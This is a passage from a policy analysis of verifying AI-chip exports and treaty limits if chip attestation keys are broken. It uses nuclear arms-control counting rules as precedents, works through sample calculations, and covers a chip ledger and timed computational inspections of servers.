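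Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months, and the government gave a public warning soon afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring, because it is evidence that other capable groups will make similar discoveries, so a single attacker may not have the method to itself for long. But it also means that a hostile government might already have it. Unlike the two companies, which wanted people to migrate, a government using the weakness to evade a treaty would have wanted them not to.

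### How quickly a forger could work

A secret break would do less damage if each forgery took time. The regulator can help to ensure this by storing every chip's public key before the break and rejecting any key that is not on the list. The manufacturer's certifying key would then be no use for inventing chips, and a forger would have to compute device keys one by one:

forgeries per year ≈ number of machines × (one year ÷ time per key).

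One fast quantum computer that took 75 minutes per key could forge attestations for about 7,000 chips a year. It would need about seven months to cover the 4,000 chips missing from the licensed data centre in the earlier example, and about seven years to cover the 50,000 unaccounted for at Megaspeed. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom computers perform basic operations 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than superconducting ones.

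| Attack | Time per key | Chips forged per year |
|---|---|---|
| One fast quantum computer | 75 minutes | 7,000 |
| Ten fast quantum computers | 75 minutes | 70,000 |
| One quantum computer 100 times slower | 5.2 days | 70 |
| New mathematics on 1,000 ordinary servers | 1 day | 365,000 |
| New mathematics on 1,000 ordinary servers | 1 minute | 526 million |

The first quantum attacks could therefore leave most attestations reliable for years, while a mathematical attack could make all of them worthless within weeks. These rates also assume the attacker breaks keys one at a time. An earlier design by Daniel Litinski needed about 200 million Toffoli gates to break a single key but only 50 million per key in a batch. Similar savings would raise the first figure in the table to about 28,000.

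A forger might also avoid the limit by computing the manufacturer's firmware-signing key. If firmware signed with that key could read out device keys, this single computation would let the forger copy the key of every chip they could obtain. Storing public keys in advance would not help, because the copied keys would match them. Before relying on the slower rates, a regulator would need good evidence from the manufacturer that firmware cannot reveal the device key.

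### When to pay for the fallback

A regulator can't observe a secret break, so it has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the chance that someone who wants to cheat can already forge attestations, *L* the yearly loss if the regulator goes on trusting them, and *C* the yearly cost of a fallback that prevents the loss. The regulator should switch when

p × L > C,

that is, when *p* is greater than C ÷ L. This is the same balance as in the model for choosing a sunset date, except that *L* includes the money saved by not running the fallback.

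Suppose that a regulator is responsible for 2.4 million legacy accelerators abroad and that the fallback costs an average of $50 per chip a year. Most chips would get no individual visit, so the cost of each chip actually inspected could be far higher. The total is $120 million. Suppose also that smugglers who could forge location replies would divert another 50,000 chips a year, and that the government would pay $25,000 to prevent each diversion. Then

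C ÷ L = $120 million ÷ $1.25 billion ≈ 0.10.

If the forger can produce all 50,000 forgeries, the regulator should switch once it thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret break. If the only plausible attacker had one fast quantum computer, it could forge attestations for about 7,000 chips a year, so the loss would fall to $175 million and the threshold would rise to 69%. Storing the public keys can therefore be worth more than a slightly better estimate of when someone will build such a computer.

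December's news can be put into the same rule, although the probabilities are guesses. Suppose there is an even chance that the undisclosed weaknesses concern elliptic curves. If they do, suppose there is a one in five chance that they make P-384 keys practical to compute, and if so, a 30% chance that a smuggler or a government helping one will have the method within a year. Multiplying these gives

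0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03.

At a probability of 3%, the full fallback isn't worth its cost, but a cheaper one might be. If spot checks at the riskiest sites cost $12 million and prevented half the loss, they would be worthwhile at any probability above about 2%, so the regulator should start them. If the NSA then told Commerce in confidence that P-384 keys were practical to compute, only the last of the three guesses would remain uncertain. The probability would rise to 30%, and Commerce should switch to the full fallback immediately.

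A regulator can stop relying on attestations immediately only if its fallback is already in place. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the steps in the NSA's urgent advice would take months to years. Some steps depend on others. For example, an agency cannot issue new certificates before it has set up the authority to sign them. A chip regulator would face a similar delay if it began hiring inspectors on the day of a break. If preparation takes a year, the regulator should begin when its estimate of the risk a year ahead reaches the threshold.

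### A latest date that a trigger can bring forward

A date and a trigger cover each other's main weakness. The date limits how long a regime can go on accepting forgeries that nobody has detected, and the trigger lets it react to an attack that comes early. Under the draft sunset clause, a warning could bring forward the stage at which attestations need supporting evidence, and a stop order could bring forward the final cutoff:

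1. The regulator issues a warning if a responsible government agency reports a new weakness in RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, if a quantum computer publicly breaks a small key or passes an agreed test, or if inspectors find credible signs of forgery.
2. The regulator issues a stop order if someone demonstrates a practical attack on a signature scheme that the chips use, if experts confirm that forgeries came from such an attack, or if the regulator concludes from secret evidence that an attack is practical.
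3. Both take effect on the day of issue. The regulator need not publish its evidence.
4. A warning lapses after a year unless the regulator renews it. A stop order is permanent.

The December announcements would have justified a warning but not a stop order. Honest owners would have had to add audit reports or accept spot checks, and their chips' replies would still have been useful as supporting evidence.

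Someone who has an attack can prove it without revealing how it works. The regulator could publish a P-384 public key made by hashing a well-known sentence to a point on the curve, so that nobody starts out with the matching private key. It would then ask the claimant to sign a message of its choosing. A valid signature would show that the claimant could compute private keys on that curve, but not how quickly or at what cost. Anthropic or OpenAI could have taken such a test in private. A government that wanted to keep its attack secret would not volunteer, so the test would mainly help confirm warnings from people who want to be believed.

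For export controls, the Commerce Department is the natural agency to issue both declarations, and NIST could provide the technical finding. Commerce would also need the right to ask the NSA whether it knows of a relevant attack. The NSA might resist, since other governments could infer from an order covering only P-384 that the weakness was in that scheme. Commerce could reduce this problem by applying each declaration to every RSA and elliptic-curve scheme on its list. The order would still reveal that there was a weakness, but not which scheme had it.

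Treaty parties couldn't leave the decision to stop relying on attestations to one government, because the government with the best code-breakers might be exploiting the break. Each party should be able to issue a warning on its own, without proof. To discourage false alarms, the warning should apply equally to the issuing party's own chips, so that it has to provide the same additional evidence as everyone else.

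A stop order has more serious consequences, so it should require either a successful public test or a majority vote of an independent technical panel. One recent model for the panel is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers with whom Anthropic shared the results of its lattice papers before publishing them. Treaty parties could appoint a similar group before any dispute arose. It would have members from several countries and perhaps two weeks to make each decision. If the panel could not agree by then, the warning would stay in force and the parties would continue to require other evidence for every chip.

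## Counting chips that cannot be checked one by one

On the day a stop order or sunset date takes effect, every legacy accelerator without other accepted evidence enters the unverified tier. The regulator must then decide how much computing power each owner has, but it will not have enough inspectors to check every chip. It can use a counting rule, which assigns each item an agreed number instead of measuring it. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote such rules into their nuclear arms treaties because neither could look freely inside the other's missiles.

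A counting rule can make some forgeries pointless. If a treaty counts every H100 as running at full speed, an owner gains nothing by forging a log that shows the chip idle. But the agreed number will be wrong for many chips, and owners will adapt to it. The arms treaties are useful mainly as a record of how states adapted to counting rules.

### SALT II counted missiles by type

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. No more than 1,320 of these could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for missiles with MIRVs, warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Satellite images showed how many silos each side had, but not whether the missile in a silo carried one warhead or ten.

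The negotiators therefore counted by type. Under the text in the State Department's *1979 SALT II* (1979), a missile type counted as MIRVed once its owner had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable warheads. Every launcher of a type tested for launching such missiles then came under the lower limit, except those used only for tests and training. All four Soviet missile types on the list counted as MIRVed even though they had also flown with a single warhead. The Soviet Union even agreed to count every long-range missile launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as MIRVed, whichever missile it held.

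This gave both sides a reason not to test several warheads on a missile they didn't want counted under the lower limit. But each launcher counted once however many warheads its missile carried, so the limit gave them no reason to load fewer warheads on a missile already counted under it. A separate provision froze the maximum number of warheads on each existing type of missile at the number its owner had already tested. For the American Minuteman III that was seven, although the United States had never deployed it with more than three and promised not to.

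Bombers posed a different problem, since one airframe can serve as a bomber or a tanker. An aircraft of a bomber type was exempt from the limit only if it had "functionally related observable differences", features visible from outside which indicated that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The absence of bomb-bay doors might have qualified, but new paint would not, and neither would a promise to use the aircraft differently. The Soviet Union had to make such changes to 31 tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

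Weapons in storage or under repair also counted until their owner dismantled or destroyed them under agreed procedures, but the negotiators exempted 177 old American launchers that were out of use and partly dismantled. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### START I assigned a number to each missile

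START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads directly, to 6,000 on each side. The parties still did not count them all. As the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains, each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that every one held a missile, and multiplied by a fixed number for that type. The number was usually the most warheads that the owner had tested on it:

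warheads counted = launchers × agreed number per missile.

For Russia's 104 SS-18 missiles, at ten warheads each, that gave 1,040. For 336 American Trident II missiles, at eight each, it gave 2,688.

The result could be far from the truth. In January 2009 the United States had 5,576 warheads under the treaty's rules, according to the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Kristensen (2009) reported in *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* that the country had only 2,126 operationally deployed that May. The second figure uses a different definition, but much of the gap came from counting weapons that were no longer there. The Air Force had emptied 100 silos without destroying them, so each still counted as if it held a loaded missile. The 56 B-1 bombers also counted, although they no longer carried nuclear weapons.

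A country got no credit for quietly taking warheads off a missile. To lower its official warhead count, it had to "download" the missile openly, under strict conditions. The State Department's *START Treaty* text let each side subtract up to 1,250 warheads from its total this way. Each downloaded Minuteman III had to have a new warhead platform, and the owner had to destroy the old one, which made it harder to put the warheads back. Missiles of the same type with different official warhead counts could not share a base.

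The negotiators also foresaw that a country might test a new missile with very few warheads to get a low number. For most new types they set a minimum based on payload. If a missile could carry 4,000 kg and its lightest tested warhead weighed 300 kg, the calculation was

0.4 × 4,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 5.3,

so the missile counted as carrying at least five.

Bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry up to 16. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one, even with 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles aboard. The Arms Control Association attributes this discount to American negotiators, who wanted bomber weapons to count for less than missile warheads. The usual justification was that bombers are slow and their commanders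 can recall them, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. The discount encouraged both sides to put more of their weapons on bombers, but for cruise-missile bombers it covered only the first 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft. Each additional one counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry.

### New START counted each bomber as one warhead

New START, which took effect in 2011, replaced the assigned warhead numbers for missiles with actual counts. Each side declared how many warheads its deployed missiles carried, and that number plus the warheads it counted for bombers could not exceed 1,550. Ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base and pick one missile to check. The host had to give them a list of the warheads on every missile there before it knew which one they would pick.

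The *New START Treaty* assigns one warhead to each deployed heavy bomber. Neither the United States nor Russia kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector counting the weapons on board would have found none.

Kristensen wrote in March 2010 that American officials had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia would not allow inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Kristensen calculated that the rule assigning one weapon to each bomber would leave about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted, and asked why negotiators who needed an arbitrary number had not chosen ten or twelve. The question was fair, because assigning ten requires no more inspection than assigning one.

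That choice greatly changed the count for Russia's bombers. In January 2009, its 77 bombers counted as 616 warheads under START I. Russia's first published New START total was 1,537 warheads, of which only 76 were for bombers, according to FAS's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. At 16 weapons each, 76 bombers could have carried 1,216.

New START removed the incentive to cut bomber weapons or keep them away from bases. Under the previous agreement, the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States counted weapons stored at bomber bases and moved many of them to central storage. A critic warned in the Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* that a country could even arm aircraft with multi-warhead ballistic missiles, and each aircraft would still count as one warhead.

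New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Six months later, the two countries were not discussing a replacement, according to Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

### Three ways to count a chip

A chip regulator could borrow START I's missile rule and count each chip at its full rated performance. It would check the number of chips at a site and multiply it by that model's rating in H100-equivalents. The regulator would not need to know how fast the chips ran or what they computed. Slowing a chip in firmware would not lower the owner's total, because someone who could forge firmware signatures could remove the limit.

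Physical changes could exempt servers from the count, as they exempted Soviet tankers. If an owner permanently removed a server's fast network connections, an inspector could see the difference, and the server would be much less useful for training large models. It could still run existing models, so a treaty that also limited inference should not exempt it.

The rating needs some protection against chips designed to rate low but still perform well. Nvidia's H20 counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents because its peak arithmetic rate is low. But it has more memory bandwidth than an H100, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can answer users' requests. Treaty parties could set a minimum rating based on memory bandwidth, much as START I set one based on payload.

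Another rule would count the most chips a site could power. The regulator would assume that a data centre was full, as START I assumed that every silo held a missile. It would need to know the site's power supply but not what was inside:

chips counted = power supply ÷ power per chip.

Owners would then have a reason not to build more supply than they needed. They would also have a reason to fill any space they had, because an empty hall would count as much as a full one. Someone determined to cheat would spread chips among buildings too small to attract attention.

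The broadest rule would count every chip the factory made. Each would count toward its last known owner's total until somebody showed that it was elsewhere or had been destroyed. SALT II similarly counted weapons until their owner had dismantled or destroyed them. The regulator could count a missing chip without finding it. Owners would want to report sales and keep proof of scrapping, and would have to be more careful about whom they sold to.

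### One data centre, three totals

Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 12,000 H100s to one company over several years. The company runs 8,500 of them in its only data centre and keeps 1,000 spares on shelves there. It sold 1,500 to a broker and sent 1,000 broken ones to a scrap dealer, but registered neither the sale nor the scrapping. The data centre has a 21-megawatt power supply, and each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, as before. A treaty allows the company 10,500 H100-equivalents.

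| Counting rule | Calculation | H100-equivalents | Ratio to chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true number running) | 8,500 | 8,500 | 1.0 |
| Rated performance of every chip on site | 8,500 + 1,000 | 9,500 | 1.1 |
| Every chip shipped, less those shown to be gone | 12,000 − 0 | 12,000 | 1.4 |
| Most H100s the site could power | 21,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW | 15,000 | 1.8 |

The highest of the three totals exceeds the lowest by 5,500, which is more than half the lowest total. The company complies if the regulator counts the chips on site but breaks the limit under either of the other rules. The power figure also depends on which chip the regulator assumes the site contains. If newer chips did twice as much computation per watt, the site could hold 30,000 H100-equivalents, and the figure would rise with every new generation even if nothing at the site changed.

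The company could bring both high totals down. If it proved that 900 of the broken chips were destroyed, and the buyers of 1,200 others came forward, its account would fall to 9,900. Under the power rule, it could get below the limit by removing electrical equipment until the site could draw no more than 14.7 megawatts. That would be expensive, but probably cheaper than digging up a missile silo, which START I required.

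Now suppose the company lied about the broker and the scrap dealer, and is running those 2,500 chips in a secret warehouse. It has 12,000 chips and has broken the limit. Counting the chips in the declared data centre still gives 9,500, so the rule that seemed most accurate for an honest company misses the violation. The power rule gives 15,000 whether or not the warehouse exists. Only the factory's records connect the company to the missing chips, although they can't show where those chips are.

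The factory's records are also the best basis for a limit because the company can lower its count by producing evidence. Of the other two rules, rated performance is a sensible way to convert the chips an inspector has seen into a total, and the power rule suits a site whose owner refuses to let inspectors in.

Export regulators would use the same records differently, because assuming that all 12,000 chips were still with the licensed buyer would help a smuggler. They should count the 2,500 chips that the company cannot present as unaccounted for. Commerce could subtract these from the company's next export licence, or refuse the licence until the company explained their absence. The power rule could occasionally expose a false claim, since a site with only 7 megawatts cannot run 10,000 H100s.

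### Chips are smaller, more numerous and easier to sell

In January 2009, the United States and Russia together had 2,012 deployed missiles and heavy bombers under START I. Nvidia had sold 8.5 million legacy accelerators by late 2025, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles and bombers. A satellite can photograph a silo or a bomber, but a server with eight H100s fits in a van and looks like any other large metal box.

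The arms treaties also did not have to deal with a second-hand market. New START forbade either side to transfer its strategic weapons to a third party or base them abroad, so a missile stayed with the same government from production to disposal. A six-year-old chip may have had several owners in different countries, some of them shell companies.

Counting each chip against its last known owner could give a good upper limit for the whole world, because every recorded chip would stay in the count until someone proved its destruction. But it could assign chips to the wrong country. Many of the chips smuggled to China, for instance, would count against companies in the United States, Malaysia or Singapore, and the Chinese buyers would have no reason to correct the record.

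Treaty parties could agree to move a fixed number of H100-equivalents from those accounts to China's without finding the chips. The Soviet agreement to count every launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk is a precedent. The negotiation would be difficult, though, because estimates of the smuggled total are so uncertain and China would have to accept a share of chips whose import it may not want to acknowledge.

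Chips are easier to monitor than missiles in some ways. Intelligence agencies had to watch test flights to learn how many warheads a missile could carry, whereas Nvidia publishes its chips' performance to sell them. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, but most of the world's legacy accelerators come from a few American designers whose sales records a smuggler doesn't control. China would have no such outside check on American production, nor would the United States on Huawei's, so each would have to inspect the other's factories or rely on its own intelligence.

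START I's negotiators counted launchers, such as missile silos, partly because they could not track warheads. Where inspectors are not allowed in, a chip treaty may similarly have to count data centres rather than chips, since data centres are large, hard to move and visible from outside. But this could miss some chips, because a few hundred can do useful work in an ordinary office building, whereas a missile needed a launcher.

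### Counting too many, or too few

Overcounting need not be unfair if the negotiators allow for it when they set the limit. The United States could live with a count of 5,576 warheads because the limit was 6,000. What an owner can actually run is

real allowance = limit ÷ (counted total ÷ true total).

In the example, with a limit of 10,500 and a ratio of 1.4, the company could run about 7,400 chips. If every party had the same ratio, they could raise the limit by 40%.

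In practice the ratios would differ and grow with time. If nobody kept proof of destruction for Nvidia's 8.5 million chips, all of them would still be on someone's account at the end of 2031. At the low rate of loss assumed earlier, only 4.7 million would still be running, and at the high rate only 1.4 million. The count would be too high by a factor of 1.8 or 6. A country that bought its chips early and threw away the broken ones would suffer most, even if it had hidden nothing.

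Treaty parties could reduce this problem by phasing the rule in. START I gave its parties seven years to reach the final limits. Chip owners could have a year or two to find old invoices and scrap certificates before an unexplained chip could put them in breach. Treaty parties could also let each owner write off a small percentage of chips a year without proof. For the company with 12,000 chips, an allowance of 5% would cover 600 in the first year. It would also let a dishonest company sell smugglers 600 chips, worth $15 million at $25,000 each, without having to explain where they went, so an export regulator should not offer such an allowance.

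Undercounting has the opposite effect. Owners of old chips might argue that an H100 will be nearly obsolete by 2031 and should count as half a chip. The company's 9,500 chips would then count as 4,750, and a limit of 10,500 would allow it to own 21,000. For each unit of the limit, an old chip would provide twice as much computing as a new one counted in full. Owners would keep H100s they would otherwise have scrapped, and buyers would pay more for them, even though these chips have the least trustworthy attestations.

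The same thing would happen if the treaty exempted legacy accelerators because they make up less than 1% of the world's computing. SALT II's exemption for 177 old launchers was safe because they were partly dismantled and could not easily return to service, but an H100 on a shelf needs only a server and a power supply to run again. If political pressure made some discount unavoidable, the parties could cap it, as START I capped its bomber discount, by applying it only to, for example, each country's first 50,000 old chips.

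A modest overcount is therefore the better default for the unverified tier. Accelerators with post-quantum keys could count at the level their attestations support, which might be lower than the default if they had spent the year running small jobs. Their owners could then fit more chips under the same limit, which would give owners of legacy chips a reason to upgrade. Other accepted evidence could also lower a legacy chip's count.

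### What a manufacturer's ledger would need

The parties to START I kept a shared database of the number, type, location and technical characteristics of the weapons, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the official American commentary. They updated it every six months and reported most changes within five days. Inspectors could make up to 15 visits a year to check it. New START's database gave each missile a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number.

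A ledger for chips would need to follow each one from the factory to its destruction.

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the chip and its board, with the chip's public key | Connects the object to its paperwork and to attestations received before a break |
| Model, arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth and power draw | Converts chips into H100-equivalents |
| Number of chips in each production batch, including rejects | Makes it harder to take chips from the factory off the books |
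| First buyer and delivery address | Opens an account |
| Every later sale or move, confirmed by both parties | Moves the chip to another account |
| Repairs, returns and replacements | Stops a supposedly broken board from reappearing elsewhere |
| Date and place of the last inspection | Shows how old the physical evidence is |
| Date, method and witness of destruction | Closes the account |

Manufacturers already know much of what belongs in the first half of the table, but they usually lose track of chips after the first sale. Counting each chip against its last known owner would help, because sellers would then want transfers recorded. But a seller could invent a buyer, so the ledger should record a transfer only after the new owner has shown the chip to an inspector or another trusted party. If a company went bankrupt with 5,000 untraced chips on its account, a treaty could count them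 against the country where the company was based. Otherwise, owners could easily remove chips from the count by closing a shell company.

Owners would also have a new reason to fake a chip's destruction. An owner could move the serial plate from a working H100 to a broken one, have a witness watch the broken one being shredded, and keep the working chip while records list it as destroyed. A serial number alone is weak proof, so the witness would need to compare physical features that are harder to move.

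Cloud companies will object that the ledger would reveal how many chips they buy. New START kept unique identifiers and exact locations out of public releases, and a chip regulator could do the same. The manufacturer could give the regulator the total for each owner, with hashes of the individual records, and disclose a full record only when an inspector had to check that chip. The regulator should sign its own copy with a post-quantum key, just as it would sign the inventory.

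Listing a number in START I's database did not generally mean the other side accepted it, so either party could challenge it later. The parties also exchanged their first data before signing the treaty, which gave them time to check it. A chip ledger should likewise start early, with an inventory taken while attestations are still reliable. Legacy accelerators missing from that inventory would count against their last recorded buyer, who may have sold them years before anyone proposed a count.

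## Inspecting chips in person

An owner can challenge the number that a counting rule assigns by allowing an in-person inspection. The Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department rely on such inspections. However, an owner can still deceive an inspector who visits.

In the Supermicro case, a US indictment alleges that the defendants filled a Southeast Asian company's warehouses with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that there were thousands of replicas. The defendants allegedly first used them to deceive the manufacturer's own auditors. Before a Commerce check in December 2025, a defendant and a broker allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, stuck them on replicas and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's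 boxes. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong.

### From the list of sites to the serial number

The licensed data centre in the earlier example should hold 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers, eight to a server. Since the break, 4,000 of the chips may have left the country.

The regulator first has to decide which sites to visit. It makes sense to visit large sites more often, because they hold most of the chips that could go missing. But the regulator should also visit some small sites at random, or smugglers will learn which sizes escape inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a government set on breaking a treaty could spread a training run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may need to watch fairly small data centres. Choosing from a list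 of declared sites also misses every undeclared one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that one system of nuclear inspections, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

Short notice limits how many missing servers an owner can replace before an inspection. If 500 servers are missing and a crew can install 50 a day, two weeks' notice is enough to borrow real servers from elsewhere and fill every gap. With two days' notice, the owner could replace only 100. Inspecting the owner's other sites on the same day stops the owner from moving servers between them. Short notice is much less effective against replicas, which can stay in the racks all year.

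At the site, the inspectors count the servers. Counting 1,250 servers at ten seconds each takes about three and a half hours, and nothing may move until the inspectors finish. The count would expose an owner who had left the racks empty, but not one who had bought replica servers.

The inspectors then number the positions and use their own equipment to draw a random sample. They must draw it after the count, because an owner who knew the sample in advance would need real hardware only in those positions. With a random sample, the inspectors can generalize from a few slow, careful tests to the whole hall, but not to a second hall next door.

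For each server in the sample, the inspectors compare the serial number on the case with the number on the circuit board, the number that the software reports and the manufacturer's records. Finding the same number at two sites would be good evidence of fraud. Matching numbers show that the paperwork is consistent, but they don't prove that the server is the one the manufacturer shipped, since stickers can be moved and altered firmware can report any number.

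### A computation that a replica cannot finish

A replica can carry the right label, but it can't do an H100's work. AI chips are built to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, so a large multiplication makes a good test. The inspector disconnects the server from the network, restarts it from a clean drive and gives each of its eight chips a different random number at the same moment. Each chip expands its number into two matrices, A and B, with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns of 8-bit whole numbers, and computes their product, C. That takes

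2 × 100,000³ = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations,

or about one second at an H100's peak rate. Chips rarely reach their peak, so the inspector might allow two seconds for each chip to return a hash of its answer. An A100, which is about a third as fast, would need more than three.

The server then has a minute to send all eight products, about 320 gigabytes, through a cable to the inspector's computer. This makes it hard for a replica to pass the problem by hidden radio to real chips in another building, because the products would take 43 minutes to come back over a link of one gigabit per second.

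The inspector's computer does not need to repeat the multiplication. It can use a shortcut that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Once it has the hash, which prevents the server from changing its answer, it picks a random list of numbers, r, and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr.

In a small example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The server returns C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2), then Br is (17, 23) and A(Br) is (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the answer passes. If the server had returned 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145) and the answer would have failed. At full size, this check takes about 30,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication, and a wrong answer will almost never pass if r comes from a large enough range.

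Passing the timed test shows that the server contains at least as much working hardware as eight H100s. Forged firmware signatures don't help the owner pass, because firmware can misreport a chip's name but can't make the chip faster. The regulator would have to base the time limit on the most efficient known program, since otherwise a slower chip could pass by running a better one.

The test does not show which model of chip did the work, because an H200 has the same peak rate as an H100 and a B200 is faster than either. An owner who replaced a smuggled H100 with a B200 would pass, but would be giving up a more valuable chip to hide the loss of a cheaper one. The test also does not show which individual H100 did the work, where it was last week or what it computed there, so an owner could present the same servers at two sites a month apart.

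### How many servers to test

At ten minutes a server, one team would need 26 working days to test all 1,250, so inspectors have to rely on a sample, as with the earlier inventory. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and the inspectors check n at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The formula multiplies the chances that each check finds nothing. If 5% of the chips are missing, one check has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine chip. The chance that 59 checks all do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the chance of catching the shortfall is about 95%.

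| Share missing | Chips missing from 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,000 | 6 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |

Inspectors need roughly 3 ÷ f checks to detect a shortfall of fraction f, and the size of the site hardly matters. Fifty-nine checks detect a 5% shortfall about as reliably among 100,000 chips as among 10,000, although 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 missing chips.

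Inspectors must spread their checks over different servers. Each server holds eight chips, and a replica server lacks all eight, so testing every chip in one server reveals little more about replicas than testing one. Testing 59 chips, each from a different server, gives a 95% chance of catching a 5% shortfall, but taking them from only eight servers to save time would reduce the chance to 34%.

A single missing chip is far harder to find, because almost every check lands on a chip that is there. Fifty-nine checks among 10,000 chips have a 0.6% chance of finding one gap. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to check 9,500. (The formula would ask for about 30,000, more than the site contains, because it assumes that inspectors might draw the same chip twice. That makes little difference in a small sample.)

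An export regulator can tolerate losing one H100, but it should worry more about a smuggling ring that takes 1% of the chips from each of 100 sites, for a total of 10,000 chips. Inspectors who checked 59 chips at one of these sites would find a missing chip only 45% of the time. If they checked 59 chips at each of five sites, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, which could be enough to start an investigation of the rest.

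Honest owners also have broken chips. If 1% of the servers at each honest site were out of order on any given day, 45% of those sites would fail at least one of 59 timed tests. An inspector should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to open the server. A broken H100 still looks like an H100, and its owner should have repair records for it.

### Two studies of what inspections cost

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a 2026 paper published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month would be enough for a million chips. With more visits to larger sites, these inspections would have an estimated 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. They would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Grunewald treats this cost as an upper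 bound because auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods.

These figures imply about $3,000 per visit and $50,000 per chip. Three thousand dollars per visit is low for officials who have to fly in, but may be realistic for a local firm.

The estimate must depend heavily on how many sites hold the million chips. If they were split equally among 140 sites, 420 random visits in six months would average three per site, and each site would have a 95% chance of at least one visit. If the same chips were spread over 1,400 sites, that chance would drop to 26%, and restoring it would take ten times as many visits. Legacy accelerators will probably spread out this way as large cloud companies sell them to smaller ones.

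Inspectors also have to detect the problem when they visit. Grunewald suggests counting the servers and selecting a small number for closer inspection. If there were 140 equal sites, 5% of a site's servers were replicas, and inspectors tested only five servers on each visit, the chance of catching the replicas within six months would be about 49%. Testing 59 per visit would bring the chance back to 94%, but each visit would take most of a day.

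| Chips and sites | Visits a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million chips, IAPS estimate | 840 | $2.5 million |
| 2.4 million legacy accelerators abroad, at the same rate | 2,016 | $6 million |
| The same 2.4 million, spread over ten times as many sites | 20,160 | $60 million |

CSET's study looks much less favourable to inspections. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate the cost of inspections and ping-based checks and how many diverted chips each would detect. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious cases.

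The two results are compatible because IAPS and CSET asked different questions. IAPS estimated the cost of reaching a chosen level of detection with inspectors, and found it trivial compared with the price of the chips. CSET compared how much each method finds for the same money. Software that times replies costs about the same for a million chips as for two million, and can check every chip every day. IAPS's earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up and running such a system for several years would cost less than $1 million. Inspections of 2.4 million chips would cost $18 million over three years, even at the lower rate in the table.

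CSET, however, assumed sound signatures in its ranking. If smugglers can forge replies, pings will find only those who don't. Pings might still catch more diverted chips per dollar for a while, because inspections cost 18 times as much and pings need to catch only one-eighteenth as many chips to match them. But pings would miss most of the diverted chips if the smugglers who could forge replies were moving most of them. No other method met CSET's standards, so the regulator would then have to pay for inspections.

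Many plans for combining timed replies with inspections would fail unnoticed if signatures were forged. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests using timed replies as the first line of detection and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This uses inspectors efficiently only while signatures are sound, because forged replies would look normal and no inspectors would be sent. A regulator should therefore always inspect some sites chosen at random, whatever the replies show.

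The cost of inspections also affects when Commerce should switch to the fallback. The earlier calculation assumed $50 per chip a year and put the threshold at a 10% chance of a secret break. At the IAPS rate of $2.50 per chip, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, or about 5% if the chips are spread over ten times as many sites. The rough 3% estimate based on the news of December 2026 lies between the two, so Commerce might learn whether to begin full inspections by finding out how many sites have legacy accelerators. These thresholds assume that inspections would deter nearly all the smuggling, which is optimistic.

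### The Bureau's 1,500 checks a year

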